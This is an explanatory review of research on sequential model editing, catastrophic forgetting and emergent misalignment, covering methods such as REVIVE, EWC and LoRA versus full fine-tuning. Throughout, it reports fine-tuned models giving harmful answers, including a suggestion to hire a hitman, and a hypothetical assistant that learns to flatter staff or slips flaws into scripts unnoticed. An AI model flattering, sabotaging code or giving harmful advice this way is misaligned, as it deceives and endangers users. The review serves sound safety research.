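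They then added random disturbances of equal size to different groups of directions. Disturbing the strongest fifth did sharp damage, while disturbing the weakest 30 per cent did little or none. As with super weights, the damage depended on the location of a change as well as its size.

The third experiment consisted of 2,000 edits, made in 20 rounds of 100 using MEMIT, an extension of ROME that changes several layers. The model held up for about ten rounds, then deteriorated quickly, and by the twentieth it had almost completely collapsed. By then, its dominant directions were nearly at right angles to the originals.

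The timing leaves some doubt about cause and effect. The team's overall measure of how well the dominant part of the matrix had survived fell sharply only after about round 15, roughly five rounds after performance began to drop. The individual directions turned more gradually, but a developer who watched only the overall measure would have noticed the problem late.

Their remedy, REVIVE, filters the updates that other editing methods produce. It expresses each update as a table of coefficients, one for each pairing of an input direction with an output direction of the original matrix, and sets to zero every coefficient that involves a protected direction. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and REVIVE protects the directions that account for 80 per cent of their sum. The first value alone reaches 80 per cent, so REVIVE protects only its input and output directions. It therefore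 zeroes five of the update's nine coefficients, those in the first row and first column.

Because the table always refers to the original matrix, the protection doesn't weaken as edits accumulate. An input that lies entirely along a protected direction gets exactly the same output from that matrix after 20,000 filtered edits as it did before the first. REVIVE therefore imposes something like a total limit on change in the protected directions, but it doesn't cap how far the matrix can move in the others, and most real inputs combine both.

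In tests with 10,000 edits, REVIVE improved every editing method the team combined it with. On ZsRE, a set of question-and-answer facts, MEMIT alone degraded rapidly, but with REVIVE the Llama3 model still gave the new answer 83 per cent of the time. The team reports that REVIVE still preserved much of the model's general ability in sequences of up to 20,000 edits. One of the methods, NSE, scored somewhat lower with REVIVE on leaving neighbouring facts unchanged.

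The weak directions may not be a safe place to put edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that some directions in a model's internal representations normally carry very weak signals, so even a small, localised edit can overwhelm them, and that these distortions build up over a sequence of edits. This doesn't flatly contradict the case for REVIVE, which concerns directions in the weights rather than in the activity they produce, but it suggests different advice. The difference matters for goals because Zhang and colleagues chose which directions to protect by their strength and tested them on language tasks. If a model's reluctance to deceive depends on weaker directions, REVIVE would steer thousands of edits towards those directions.

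### Computing every edit from the original model

The newest results, from Liu and colleagues in November 2026, suggest that each edit's starting point matters most. Researchers already knew that a model could absorb thousands of edits calculated together as a batch, but that the same edits made one at a time had ruined it. In a test on a Llama3 model, two leading sequential methods failed after 2,000 edits, while batch editing still worked after 10,000.

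Liu and colleagues compared three ways of making edits one at a time and proved an upper bound on how much the weights can grow under each.

| Method | What each new edit takes into account | Bound on growth after t edits |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | A sample of the original model's keys | Proportional to t |
| History-regularised | The keys of earlier edits as well | Proportional to 1 + log t |
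| Batch-equivalent | Earlier keys and their intended values, measured from the original weights | Constant |

The first bound grows linearly because each edit can add at most a fixed amount and nothing is subtracted. The second method divides each correction by a quantity that grows as keys accumulate. The hundredth edit can therefore add only about a hundredth as much as the first, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like a logarithm. If the first edit could add 1 unit under both methods, the bounds after 10,000 edits would be 10,000 units for the first and about 10 for the second.

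After every edit, the third method gives the same matrix as solving for all the edits so far in one batch from the original weights. The corrections and the quantity that divides them then grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays bounded. The order of the edits doesn't affect the result, and errors in one step don't carry over to the next.

The analysis also covers PRUNE and three similar methods, which work much like step limits: they trim each update after another method has calculated it. Trimming does not change how the bound grows. In the experiments it only delayed collapse, by a few hundred edits at most, whereas taking earlier edits into account kept models working for thousands of edits.

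The bounds depend on the keys and corrections staying within a fixed size. Near collapse, both grow along with the weights, and growth can then become explosive. The exact match with batch editing also holds only if the engineer keeps the original model and either edits a single layer or treats each layer independently. Even under a constant ceiling, the weights can still grow. When the team made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, the overall size of the weights in one edited layer rose by 25 per cent between the thousandth edit and the last.

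Even so, the model remained capable. It gave the new answer for 91 per cent of the edited facts, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 72.5 per cent after 1,000 edits to 70.5 after 10,000. But locality was only 11 per cent after the first 1,000 edits and 9 per cent at the end. By this measure, the model had stopped giving its original answers to most of the unrelated prompts long before its general ability noticeably declined.

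## Which measure of change best predicts what a learning system forgets?

A neural network that learns something new can lose abilities that nobody meant to change. When the loss is severe, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Both repeated edits and ordinary training can cause it. For ordinary training, researchers have compared many measures of change to see which best predicts forgetting. In the most thorough comparison, the change in a model's outputs on the new task predicted forgetting much better than the change in its weights. Later studies found a weaker relation between output change and forgetting, and almost all of this work measures abilities rather than goals.

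Every method involves a trade-off between stability and the ability to learn. Freezing all the weights prevents forgetting, but it also prevents learning, so a fair comparison has to use training runs in which the models learned about equally well. Mixing old training data with the new reduces forgetting, but it requires developers to store the old data and train on it again each time.

### Springs on the important weights

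Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed protecting each weight according to its importance. Many different settings of a network's weights perform equally well, so a good solution to a new task B probably exists close to the solution for an old task A. To find it, their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ\*ᵢ)²

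Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is a weight, and θ\*ᵢ is its value after training on task A. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how much performance on task A depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with stiffer springs on the more important ones.

Suppose task B alone would move two weights from 0 to 1, with an error of ½(θ − 1)² for each. With the penalty, each weight settles at 1/(1 + λF). If λF is 9 for the first weight and 1/9 for the second, the first moves to 0.1 and the second to 0.9.

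Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Ordinary training made the network forget the first task. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the first task much better, but the network then couldn't learn the second one properly. EWC allowed it to learn both. They also tested agents on ten Atari games, with a score of one point per game for matching human level. An agent with ordinary training never scored more than one point in total, while agents with EWC learned several games.

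When a network trains on a third task, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps the penalty for moving important weights away from their values after the first task, and adds a similar penalty for the second. Training therefore still pulls the network towards its first solution, whereas a KL penalty does not keep that pull if developers repeatedly reset its reference model. But EWC protects only the weights that matter for the tasks its designers chose to measure.

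### What RL's Razor compared

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of training a model on a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate supplied answers. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones. They used no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning.

The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator. They then tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming, and the robot-control model on opening and closing drawers. They repeated the training with many settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well.

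With reinforcement learning, performance on the old tests hardly changed as the models improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning brought similar improvements but caused substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss on the old tests. Using a larger model didn't help on the chemistry task, where models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all showed the same trade-off.

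To find which kind of change predicted forgetting, the team needed hundreds of complete training runs, so they built a much smaller experiment called ParityMNIST. A small network had to label images of digits, and any digit of the same parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct labels for an image of a 4. The network first learned this task while also learning to classify images of clothing. The team then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One supervised version trained the network to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity.

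The table gives the R² for each measure, the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounted for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (the most it stretches any input) | 0.58 |
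| Squared-distance measure (L2) of output change | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes (L1) | 0.34 |

Forward KL is D(π₀‖π), with the original model first, and reverse KL is D(π‖π₀), with the new model first. Forward KL grows especially fast when the model stops giving answers it used to give often.

All these output measures come from the new task, so developers can calculate them without the old data. The size of the weight changes did not reliably predict how much a run forgot. Even weighting the changes by importance, as EWC does, gave an R² of only 0.58. EWC could still reduce forgetting, because penalising a measure during training can help even if that measure predicts forgetting poorly across ordinary runs.

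Neither the number of weights changed nor the rank of the change distinguished the two methods. Every method produced changes of full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning leaves most weights effectively unchanged, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this in their own runs to bfloat16, a number format that stores so few digits that many small updates are lost to rounding. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse, but the models performed identically.

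In the language-model experiments, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

They also tested whether KL was more than a by-product of the training method. For each digit image, they calculated the fully correct answers that were closest in KL to the original network's, then taught those answers with supervised fine-tuning. The network trained on these "oracle" answers forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. So supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to cause more forgetting, and much depends on which correct answers are used for training. Calculating the oracle answers is easy only in a task this simple, though.

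### Why reinforcement learning stays closer

Reinforcement learning of this kind is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it currently produces. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network gives each even digit a probability of 18 per cent and each odd digit 2 per cent, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. Rewarding correct answers moves probability away from the odd digits but does not favour one even digit over another. The closest fully correct distribution gives each even digit 20 per cent and has a reverse KL of −log 0.9, or about 0.11. Always answering 0 would be equally correct, but has a reverse KL of −log 0.18, or about 1.7.

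Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, on-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy. Real neural networks don't generally satisfy those conditions, so the theorem explains why such training tends to stay close to the starting policy but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning both in training on the model's own answers (on-policy data) and in discouraging wrong answers. To separate the effects of these two features, the team compared four algorithms on the chemistry task. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers forgot about as little as ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that learned from both right and wrong answers written by other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The reduced forgetting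 therefore came from the on-policy data.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently came to the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. In one case, supervised fine-tuning raised a Llama model's score on general knowledge by 11 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the score by almost 15 points with no loss elsewhere.

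Their models usually retained just as much when the team removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, so the penalty's pull towards a fixed reference wasn't what prevented forgetting in these fairly short runs. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but not when it generated them only once, before training.

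Training a model on another model's answers risks more forgetting when the two are very different. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a large Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model. Gemma's forgetting was much broader, which the paper attributes to a poorer match with the large Qwen model.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple model whose behaviour is a mixture of an old part and a new part. If supervised fine-tuning uses only new data, the best fit gives the old part a weight of zero, even though the model could represent both parts perfectly. If 20 per cent of the data is old, that weight is exactly 20 per cent. On-policy training towards a target that includes the old part barely disturbs that part, as long as the old and new parts overlap very little.

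Chen and colleagues found in a simulation with bell curves that reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting when the new task is far from anything the model already does. The digit example suggests the same, because the smallest possible reverse KL for a fully correct policy is minus the logarithm of the original success rate. That minimum is 0.11 for a model that starts at 90 per cent and 4.6 for one that starts at 1 per cent.

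### Where the KL rule becomes unreliable

Chen and colleagues also tested the KL rule directly and found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting, which means a straight line accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation. That percentage isn't strictly comparable with the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, which comes from a fitted curve, but the relation is clearly weaker.

The overall correlation is weak partly because it combines three tasks with very different KL values. Fine-tuning on the arithmetic puzzles produced values of around 800 to 1,250, compared with 3 to 61 on the other two tasks. When calculated for each task from the paper's figures, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both general knowledge and arithmetic, though each rests on only six runs.

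These higher figures mostly reflect the large gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. KL predicted forgetting poorly among the supervised runs. The team did two of these runs for each model and task, one using the model's own earlier answers and one using a larger model's. In four of the six comparisons, the version with the larger KL forgot less. One small Qwen model lost 14 points on other tasks at a KL of 3.0, but 12 points at a KL of 9.2.

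Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found an even less regular relationship between KL and forgetting when they taught models new facts from documents. They calculated eight correlations, one for each combination of two models, two sets of documents and two abilities. Five were positive and three negative, and they ranged from −0.55 to 0.54. Each is based on only six training methods, so the correlations are very uncertain, but they give little support for a general law.

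Penalising KL divergence did not reliably reduce forgetting either. Teaching a Qwen model about invented news events lowered its instruction-following score from 81 to 66, or to 70 with a KL penalty. With a Llama model, the penalty made the result slightly worse. LoRA kept the Qwen model's score at 76, but the model learned less of the news, scoring 36 per cent on questions about it instead of 41.

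The size of the weight change can still help predict forgetting when it differs enormously between methods. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with a method that makes random changes to all the weights and favours those that score well. After 500 steps, the random method had moved the weights about a thousand times as far. Its accuracy on an older common-sense test fell by roughly 10 per cent from its best level, while accuracy under reinforcement learning stayed stable. The decline continued after the model had largely stopped improving at its new task. The two methods also differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the size of the weight change.

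Other researchers look at the direction of change. Training on any one example pushes the weights in a particular direction. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found that forgetting was concentrated in old examples whose direction strongly opposed that of the new data. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) instead examined the internal circuits of a Qwen model trained on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind the model's old abilities than supervised fine-tuning did, but was slower to learn the new task. The paper suggests that circuit preservation may help explain forgetting where KL alone does not.

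Measuring how a model responds to small weight changes is not enough to predict what a full training run will do. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tracked each fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. A model forgets a fact when its margin falls below zero. They changed the weights slightly in a few directions, recorded how the margins moved, and used the results to predict the effects of other small changes. These predictions closely matched the measured effects, with correlations of at least 0.974 at the main training speed. But all five forecasts of forgetting based on this method failed. In one small model, forgetting a fact took a change about 18 times larger than any they had checked.

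They had more success with an upper limit on the probability of forgetting a particular fact:

exp(−(a − R)² / (2[V + c(a − R)/3]))

Here a is the distance from the fact's margin to a boundary just above zero, V measures the random variation between training runs, and c is the largest effect of one step. R measures how much the fact's sensitivity to changes in the weights shifts during training. With a = 2, R = 0.5, V = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the limit is about 1 per cent. If R rises to 1.5, the limit is 56 per cent, which is too high to be very reassuring.

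The formula assumes that margins respond linearly to training, so Su and Zhang tested it on new runs. It held in all 112 conditions, but it gives a guarantee only for facts with R smaller than a. A version without R covered more facts but failed in 14 conditions, always on facts where R was at least as large as a.

### Confining learning to a few memory slots

Training only a few weights can greatly reduce forgetting if the model has a suitable place to store new information. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a language model in which a memory with a million slots replaced one of the usual feed-forward networks. For each piece of text, the model looks up the few slots that best match it and combines their contents.

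Updating every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. The team therefore gave each slot a score:

score = (slot's share of lookups in the new data) × log[(B + 1)/(b + 1)]

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1 per cent of lookups in the new data. The first scores 0.00001 if 999 of 1,000 ordinary batches use it, and the second scores 0.046 if only nine do. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

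The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts and tested it on a different set of questions. For the same amount of new learning, its score fell by 89 per cent with full fine-tuning, 71 per cent with LoRA, and 11 per cent with sparse memory, which updated 500 slots at each step.

The choice of slots mattered as well as their number. When the team updated the same number of slots but chose the ones the new data used most, the model learned about as much but forgot more. The choice of weights mattered similarly in the super-weight experiment.

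Two 2026 studies adapted the method to an existing Qwen model with half a billion weights. One of them, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues), replaced three of the model's feed-forward networks with memories. This damaged the model's general ability, which further training restored. Sparse updates then taught it new facts with little forgetting. The study also tried choosing slots by their contribution to a KL divergence between new and ordinary slot usage. That rule worked better on one set of facts and slightly worse on another.

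Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, taught the same model to answer medical exam questions. Sparse updates improved its score by 2.5 percentage points and kept two measures of its older abilities within about a point of the original. LoRA and full fine-tuning produced larger gains but clearly worsened both measures. So the method doesn't always avoid the trade-off between learning and forgetting, though it largely did in Lin and colleagues' study. None of these three studies tested whether the method preserves values.

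### Keeping skills without keeping values

The benchmarks in these studies mostly test whether a model can still answer questions, write programs or follow instructions. An agent could pass all of them and still use its abilities for a different purpose. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, but averaged them with tests of ability. Suppose a model trained on general knowledge loses 12 points on both safety tests and gains 8 on each of the other three. The average change is zero, so this measure would show no forgetting.

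Values may be easier for a model to lose than basic knowledge. Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests late in training, and Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the abilities that improved most in this late stage also declined most after further fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. These figures may be somewhat too high because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the score between the two stages, so any error in that score affects both. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar pattern in another model, which forgot less of the material already covered in its first stage of training. Neither study measured goals, so the claim that late-trained values are equally fragile remains an inference.

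*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) comes closer by tracking a score for safe answers, though this still measures behaviour. Across 48 fine-tuning settings, it compared two versions of a Mistral model, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with a method designed to make good behaviour survive later training. The second version did better even when fine-tuning moved the models only slightly in KL. A limit on KL alone therefore doesn't determine how much safe behaviour will survive, since that also depends on the model's earlier training.

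Staying close to the original model also offers little protection if the reward favours the wrong behaviour. Suppose the nightly assistant answers awkward questions accurately 90 per cent of the time and with flattery the other 10 per cent, and staff approve only of the flattery. Reinforcement learning would favour the closest policy that always wins approval, which on these questions is to flatter every time. The assistant could change in this way without losing any of the skills that the benchmarks measure.

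## Can narrow training change a model's values broadly?

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow harmful task can make it give harmful answers on many unrelated subjects. This effect, called emergent misalignment, shows that limiting a change to one subject does not keep its effects there. Limiting the change to a low rank doesn't reliably help either, and in one comparison the effects of a low-rank update spread further than those of training all the weights. The experiments give good evidence of broad changes in behaviour, but it is much less clear that the models acquire new goals.

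### What 6,000 insecure programs did to GPT-4o

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each training answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, such as a function that copies a file and then lets every user of the computer alter it. Nothing in the answers mentioned the flaws.

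The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to eight questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, when a user said they were fed up with their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent.

These rates don't apply to conversation in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers had picked the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

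Betley and colleagues ran three controls to find the cause of the effect. They trained some models on secure code and others to stop refusing harmful requests. A third group trained on the same insecure code, but with users explicitly asking for it, for instance for a class. None of these models showed similar broad misalignment, so the flawed code alone can't explain the result. The team suggests that the effect depends on the intent implied by the training examples, because an assistant seems malicious when it slips flaws into someone's program without warning, but not when the user asked for them.

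The nightly assistant could meet both kinds of data. If staff ask it for broken scripts to use in security training, learning from those conversations should do little harm. If it has been putting the same flaws into ordinary scripts unnoticed, training on those scripts could affect its answers about other things. The risk also depends on how much of the data is bad. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that, in earlier work on GPT-4o, about 75 per cent of the code in the training data had to be bad to cause broad misalignment, but only about 25 per cent of the health advice did.

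The effect also depends on the question's format. Betley and colleagues trained other models to continue lists of numbers, using lists written by a model that had been told to be evil. These models gave the most misaligned answers when the questions had the same format as the training data. Asking the insecure-code models to answer as Python code also raised their misalignment rates, even in models that had seemed unaffected. A developer who tests a model only with ordinary questions could therefore miss its misalignment.

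### Can developers stop training in time?

If a model learned its task before becoming misaligned, developers could stop training before the misalignment appeared. To check this, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model, on secure or insecure code and tested them every ten steps. After about 40 steps, the two groups began to differ in their answers to unrelated questions. The code they wrote already differed by then, but the insecure-code models kept improving at their task afterwards. Stopping at step 40 would have left that task only partly learned, so the team concluded that early stopping was not a simple remedy.

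Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 became misaligned both times, and three more did once. In five of the seven affected runs, they could stop training before the misalignment appeared and still keep at least 90 per cent of the coding skill.

This worked much less well with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none could keep 90 per cent of the new skill without the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the subject, because advice that endangers patients is already close to their test's questions about harm. They also counted a stopping point as "safe" if it showed no statistically significant misalignment, so they may have missed smaller changes.

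The researchers couldn't save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 3 per cent of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 per cent of the skill. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit the size of changes, but it doesn't show that limiting step size is enough, because an agent that trains every night will keep adding steps.

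### When the more confined update spread further

Drake and Eberstadt used the same insecure code on Qwen2.5-32B to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. In one of the model's square matrices, LoRA at rank 32 trains 1.25 per cent as many numbers as full fine-tuning. If confining a change kept its effects narrow, LoRA should have been the safer method.

LoRA was less safe than full fine-tuning. Over four training runs, the instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time after LoRA and 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. After LoRA on secure code, the rate was about 0.1 per cent. Because the two methods had used different learning rates, the researchers repeated the LoRA run with the same learning rate and software as full fine-tuning and got a similar result, 3.5 per cent against 0.1 per cent.

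They also looked at what had changed inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, P, which they call the persona direction because it seems to represent a broadly malicious character. If Δ is the average change in activations that fine-tuning causes, then

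cos(Δ, P) = (Δ · P) / (‖Δ‖ ‖P‖)

measures how closely the change follows that direction. It is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The table gives results from one training run for each kind of update.

| Update | Misaligned answers | cos(Δ, P) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
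| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 |

At lower ranks, the misalignment spread more and the change followed the persona direction more closely. But rank isn't the only difference between the rows, since the rank-64 updates also fitted the training data better than the rank-1 updates. When the researchers measured activations on a separate set of texts, the order was the same but all four cosines were negative. It is therefore safer to conclude that full fine-tuning followed the persona direction least than to conclude that it moved the model away from that direction.

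Full fine-tuning moved the activations about 1.75 times as far as rank-1 LoRA did, yet its effects hardly spread, while those of rank-1 LoRA spread most. A limit on that distance could therefore have blocked full fine-tuning and allowed rank-1 LoRA.

Drake and Eberstadt then tested whether full fine-tuning had avoided the broad effect because its weight changes were so large. They added a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights. As they strengthened the penalty, the model stopped learning to write insecure code, but misaligned answers stayed at about 1 per cent or below. So the large weight changes were not the reason full fine-tuning had stayed narrow. The experiment can't show whether such a penalty would prevent emergent misalignment, because full fine-tuning caused almost none even without it.

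### A malicious character as a shortcut

Their explanation is that adopting a malicious character is a shortcut when an update has limited capacity. To write insecure code well, a model has to learn which safety check to leave out of which program. An update that can make many independent adjustments can teach this directly. A very restricted update can partly achieve the same result by making the model more like someone who doesn't care what happens to the user, which also leads the model to give bad advice on other subjects, such as marriage.

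This requires the character to exist in the model already. The researchers could distinguish misaligned from aligned answers using the activations of the base model, before it was trained to be an assistant. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are similar directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. They become active before a model begins its answer and predict which character it will adopt.

To test whether the persona helps with the task, Drake and Eberstadt pushed the original model's activations slightly along P while it processed the insecure code, and measured the effect on the loss, the error that training reduces. The slope was −0.52, so moving towards the persona made the insecure code easier to predict. A random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, the slope along P was only −0.004, as one would expect if the model had learned the task directly and no longer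 needed the shortcut.

However, the slope for secure code was −0.37, about 70 per cent as large, and training on secure code didn't make the model misaligned. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something other than misalignment, perhaps a general tendency to write code.

Further support came from changing the training prompts to describe the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, which reduced misaligned answers after LoRA from 4.75 per cent to zero. But the share of the model's code that was insecure also fell, from 28 to 10 per cent, so the model may have learned less of the task.

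### Transplanting the persona direction

A direction can be associated with misaligned answers without causing them. To test whether P causes them, Drake and Eberstadt took P from one fine-tuned model and added it to another model's activations while that model answered questions, without changing any weights. The two models shared only their original training, so the second had never been trained on the insecure code.

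On average across three versions of the experiment, 2.8 per cent of the second model's answers were misaligned, against about 1.1 per cent with a random direction of the same size. The average excludes a fourth version because its source model had produced too few misaligned answers to calculate a direction. On 20 questions that were not used to find P, the rates were 6.3 and 3.4 per cent. The direction therefore causes some broad misalignment, but the effect is small.

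The effect of adding P also depends on the model. In the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model, it produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts. Adding a persona vector that the researchers had built in that model, without using any emergently misaligned answers, produced misaligned answers 11.5 per cent of the time. No single "evil" direction works everywhere, and the directions they found for code, medical, financial and sports data overlapped only partly.

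The researchers chose a model trained on bad medical advice for the removal test because it gave many more misaligned answers. Removing the model's own persona direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers from about 21 to 10 per cent, so about half the misalignment remained. Removing a random direction made almost no difference.

### Openly harmful data spread under both methods

Full fine-tuning lost its advantage when the training data were openly harmful. After training on bad medical advice, the instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 25 per cent of the time with LoRA and 22 per cent with full fine-tuning. After training on good medical advice, neither rate exceeded 1 per cent. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that bad medical advice is so close to general misalignment that a model becomes broadly misaligned by learning the task, with or without a shortcut.

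The researchers tried to prevent this by continually pushing the model's activations away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on the medical data. Instead, this raised misaligned answers from an average of 19 per cent to 28 per cent, with an increase in all three training runs. In a smaller Qwen model with 7 billion weights, they rose from 24 to 50 per cent. Pushing in random directions did not increase misaligned answers.

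One possible reason is that the model learned to compensate for the subtraction. Suppose fitting the medical data requires a shift of 5 units along P, and the researchers subtract 4 units throughout training. The model then has to learn a shift of 9 to fit the data, and all 9 remain when the subtraction stops.

A different intervention on the same kind of direction helped when the model was trained on insecure code with LoRA. The researchers removed the activations' component along P during training, and 2.0 per cent of the model's coherent prose answers were then misaligned, compared with 5.1 per cent when they removed a random direction. They attribute the contrast with the medical result to the training data, but the method may matter as well. A model can offset a fixed subtraction by moving further along the direction, whereas complete removal cancels any such movement. Either way, developers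 can't assume that working against a known bad direction will make training safer.

The comparison has important limits. It comes almost entirely from one family of models. LoRA produced no broad misalignment in one of its five main runs on the instruction-tuned model, and smaller Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no clear effect of rank. Some other results rest on a single run. The rates for insecure code are low enough that errors by the judge model could matter, although it agreed well with GPT-4o and with human ratings. In another family, Google's Gemma, a 27-billion-weight model learned to write insecure code under LoRA but became only marginally more misaligned. The results refute the idea that a lower-rank change always has narrower effects, but they don't show that full fine-tuning is generally safer.

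### What predicts how far misalignment spreads

More openly harmful training data did not always cause more misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt used ratings of how explicit the harm was in four datasets, then fully fine-tuned the model on each. Reckless advice about extreme sports was the most explicit, but the model trained on it gave misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent after training on risky financial advice and 22 per cent after training on the less explicit medical advice.

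Ranking the four datasets by the slope of the loss along each one's persona direction gave the correct order, with the slope for insecure code almost zero. A random ordering of four datasets would be correct one time in 24. The researchers also calculated the slopes after training, so they haven't yet used the method to predict misalignment in advance.

A more practical measure is how well a model has learned the harmful task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a lower loss on the narrow data generally went with more misalignment elsewhere. To look for a way to learn the task without this side effect, they tried 29 learning-rate schedules while training one Qwen model on risky financial advice. None gave a clearly better result. On their set of 320 questions, the largest advantage of any run over another with a higher loss was about 2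 points out of 100.

This relation may hold only when the runs use the same kind of update. Zhang and colleagues used only LoRA, and in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, the rank-64 updates had a lower loss than the rank-1 updates but caused less misalignment. A developer therefore can't determine from low loss alone whether a model learned the task directly or through a shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict which questions the model would answer badly after fine-tuning. The activations from each question before fine-tuning accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores afterwards. Questions that the model represented similarly to the training prompts also tended to shift in a similar way. Developers could use these findings to choose which questions to test first, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

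Susceptibility differs greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training subject. If a behaviour's rate rises from r to r′, their score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise in deceptive answers from 60 to 76 per cent scores 0.16/0.40 = 0.4. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two newest models in the test. The other, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception.

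It is too early to conclude that newer models are immune. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and in 48 of its 64 layers, LoRA did not change the parts that combine information across the text. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result. If so, limiting which parts training could change did help in this case, but nobody has yet tested the explanation by training the parts that LoRA left unchanged.

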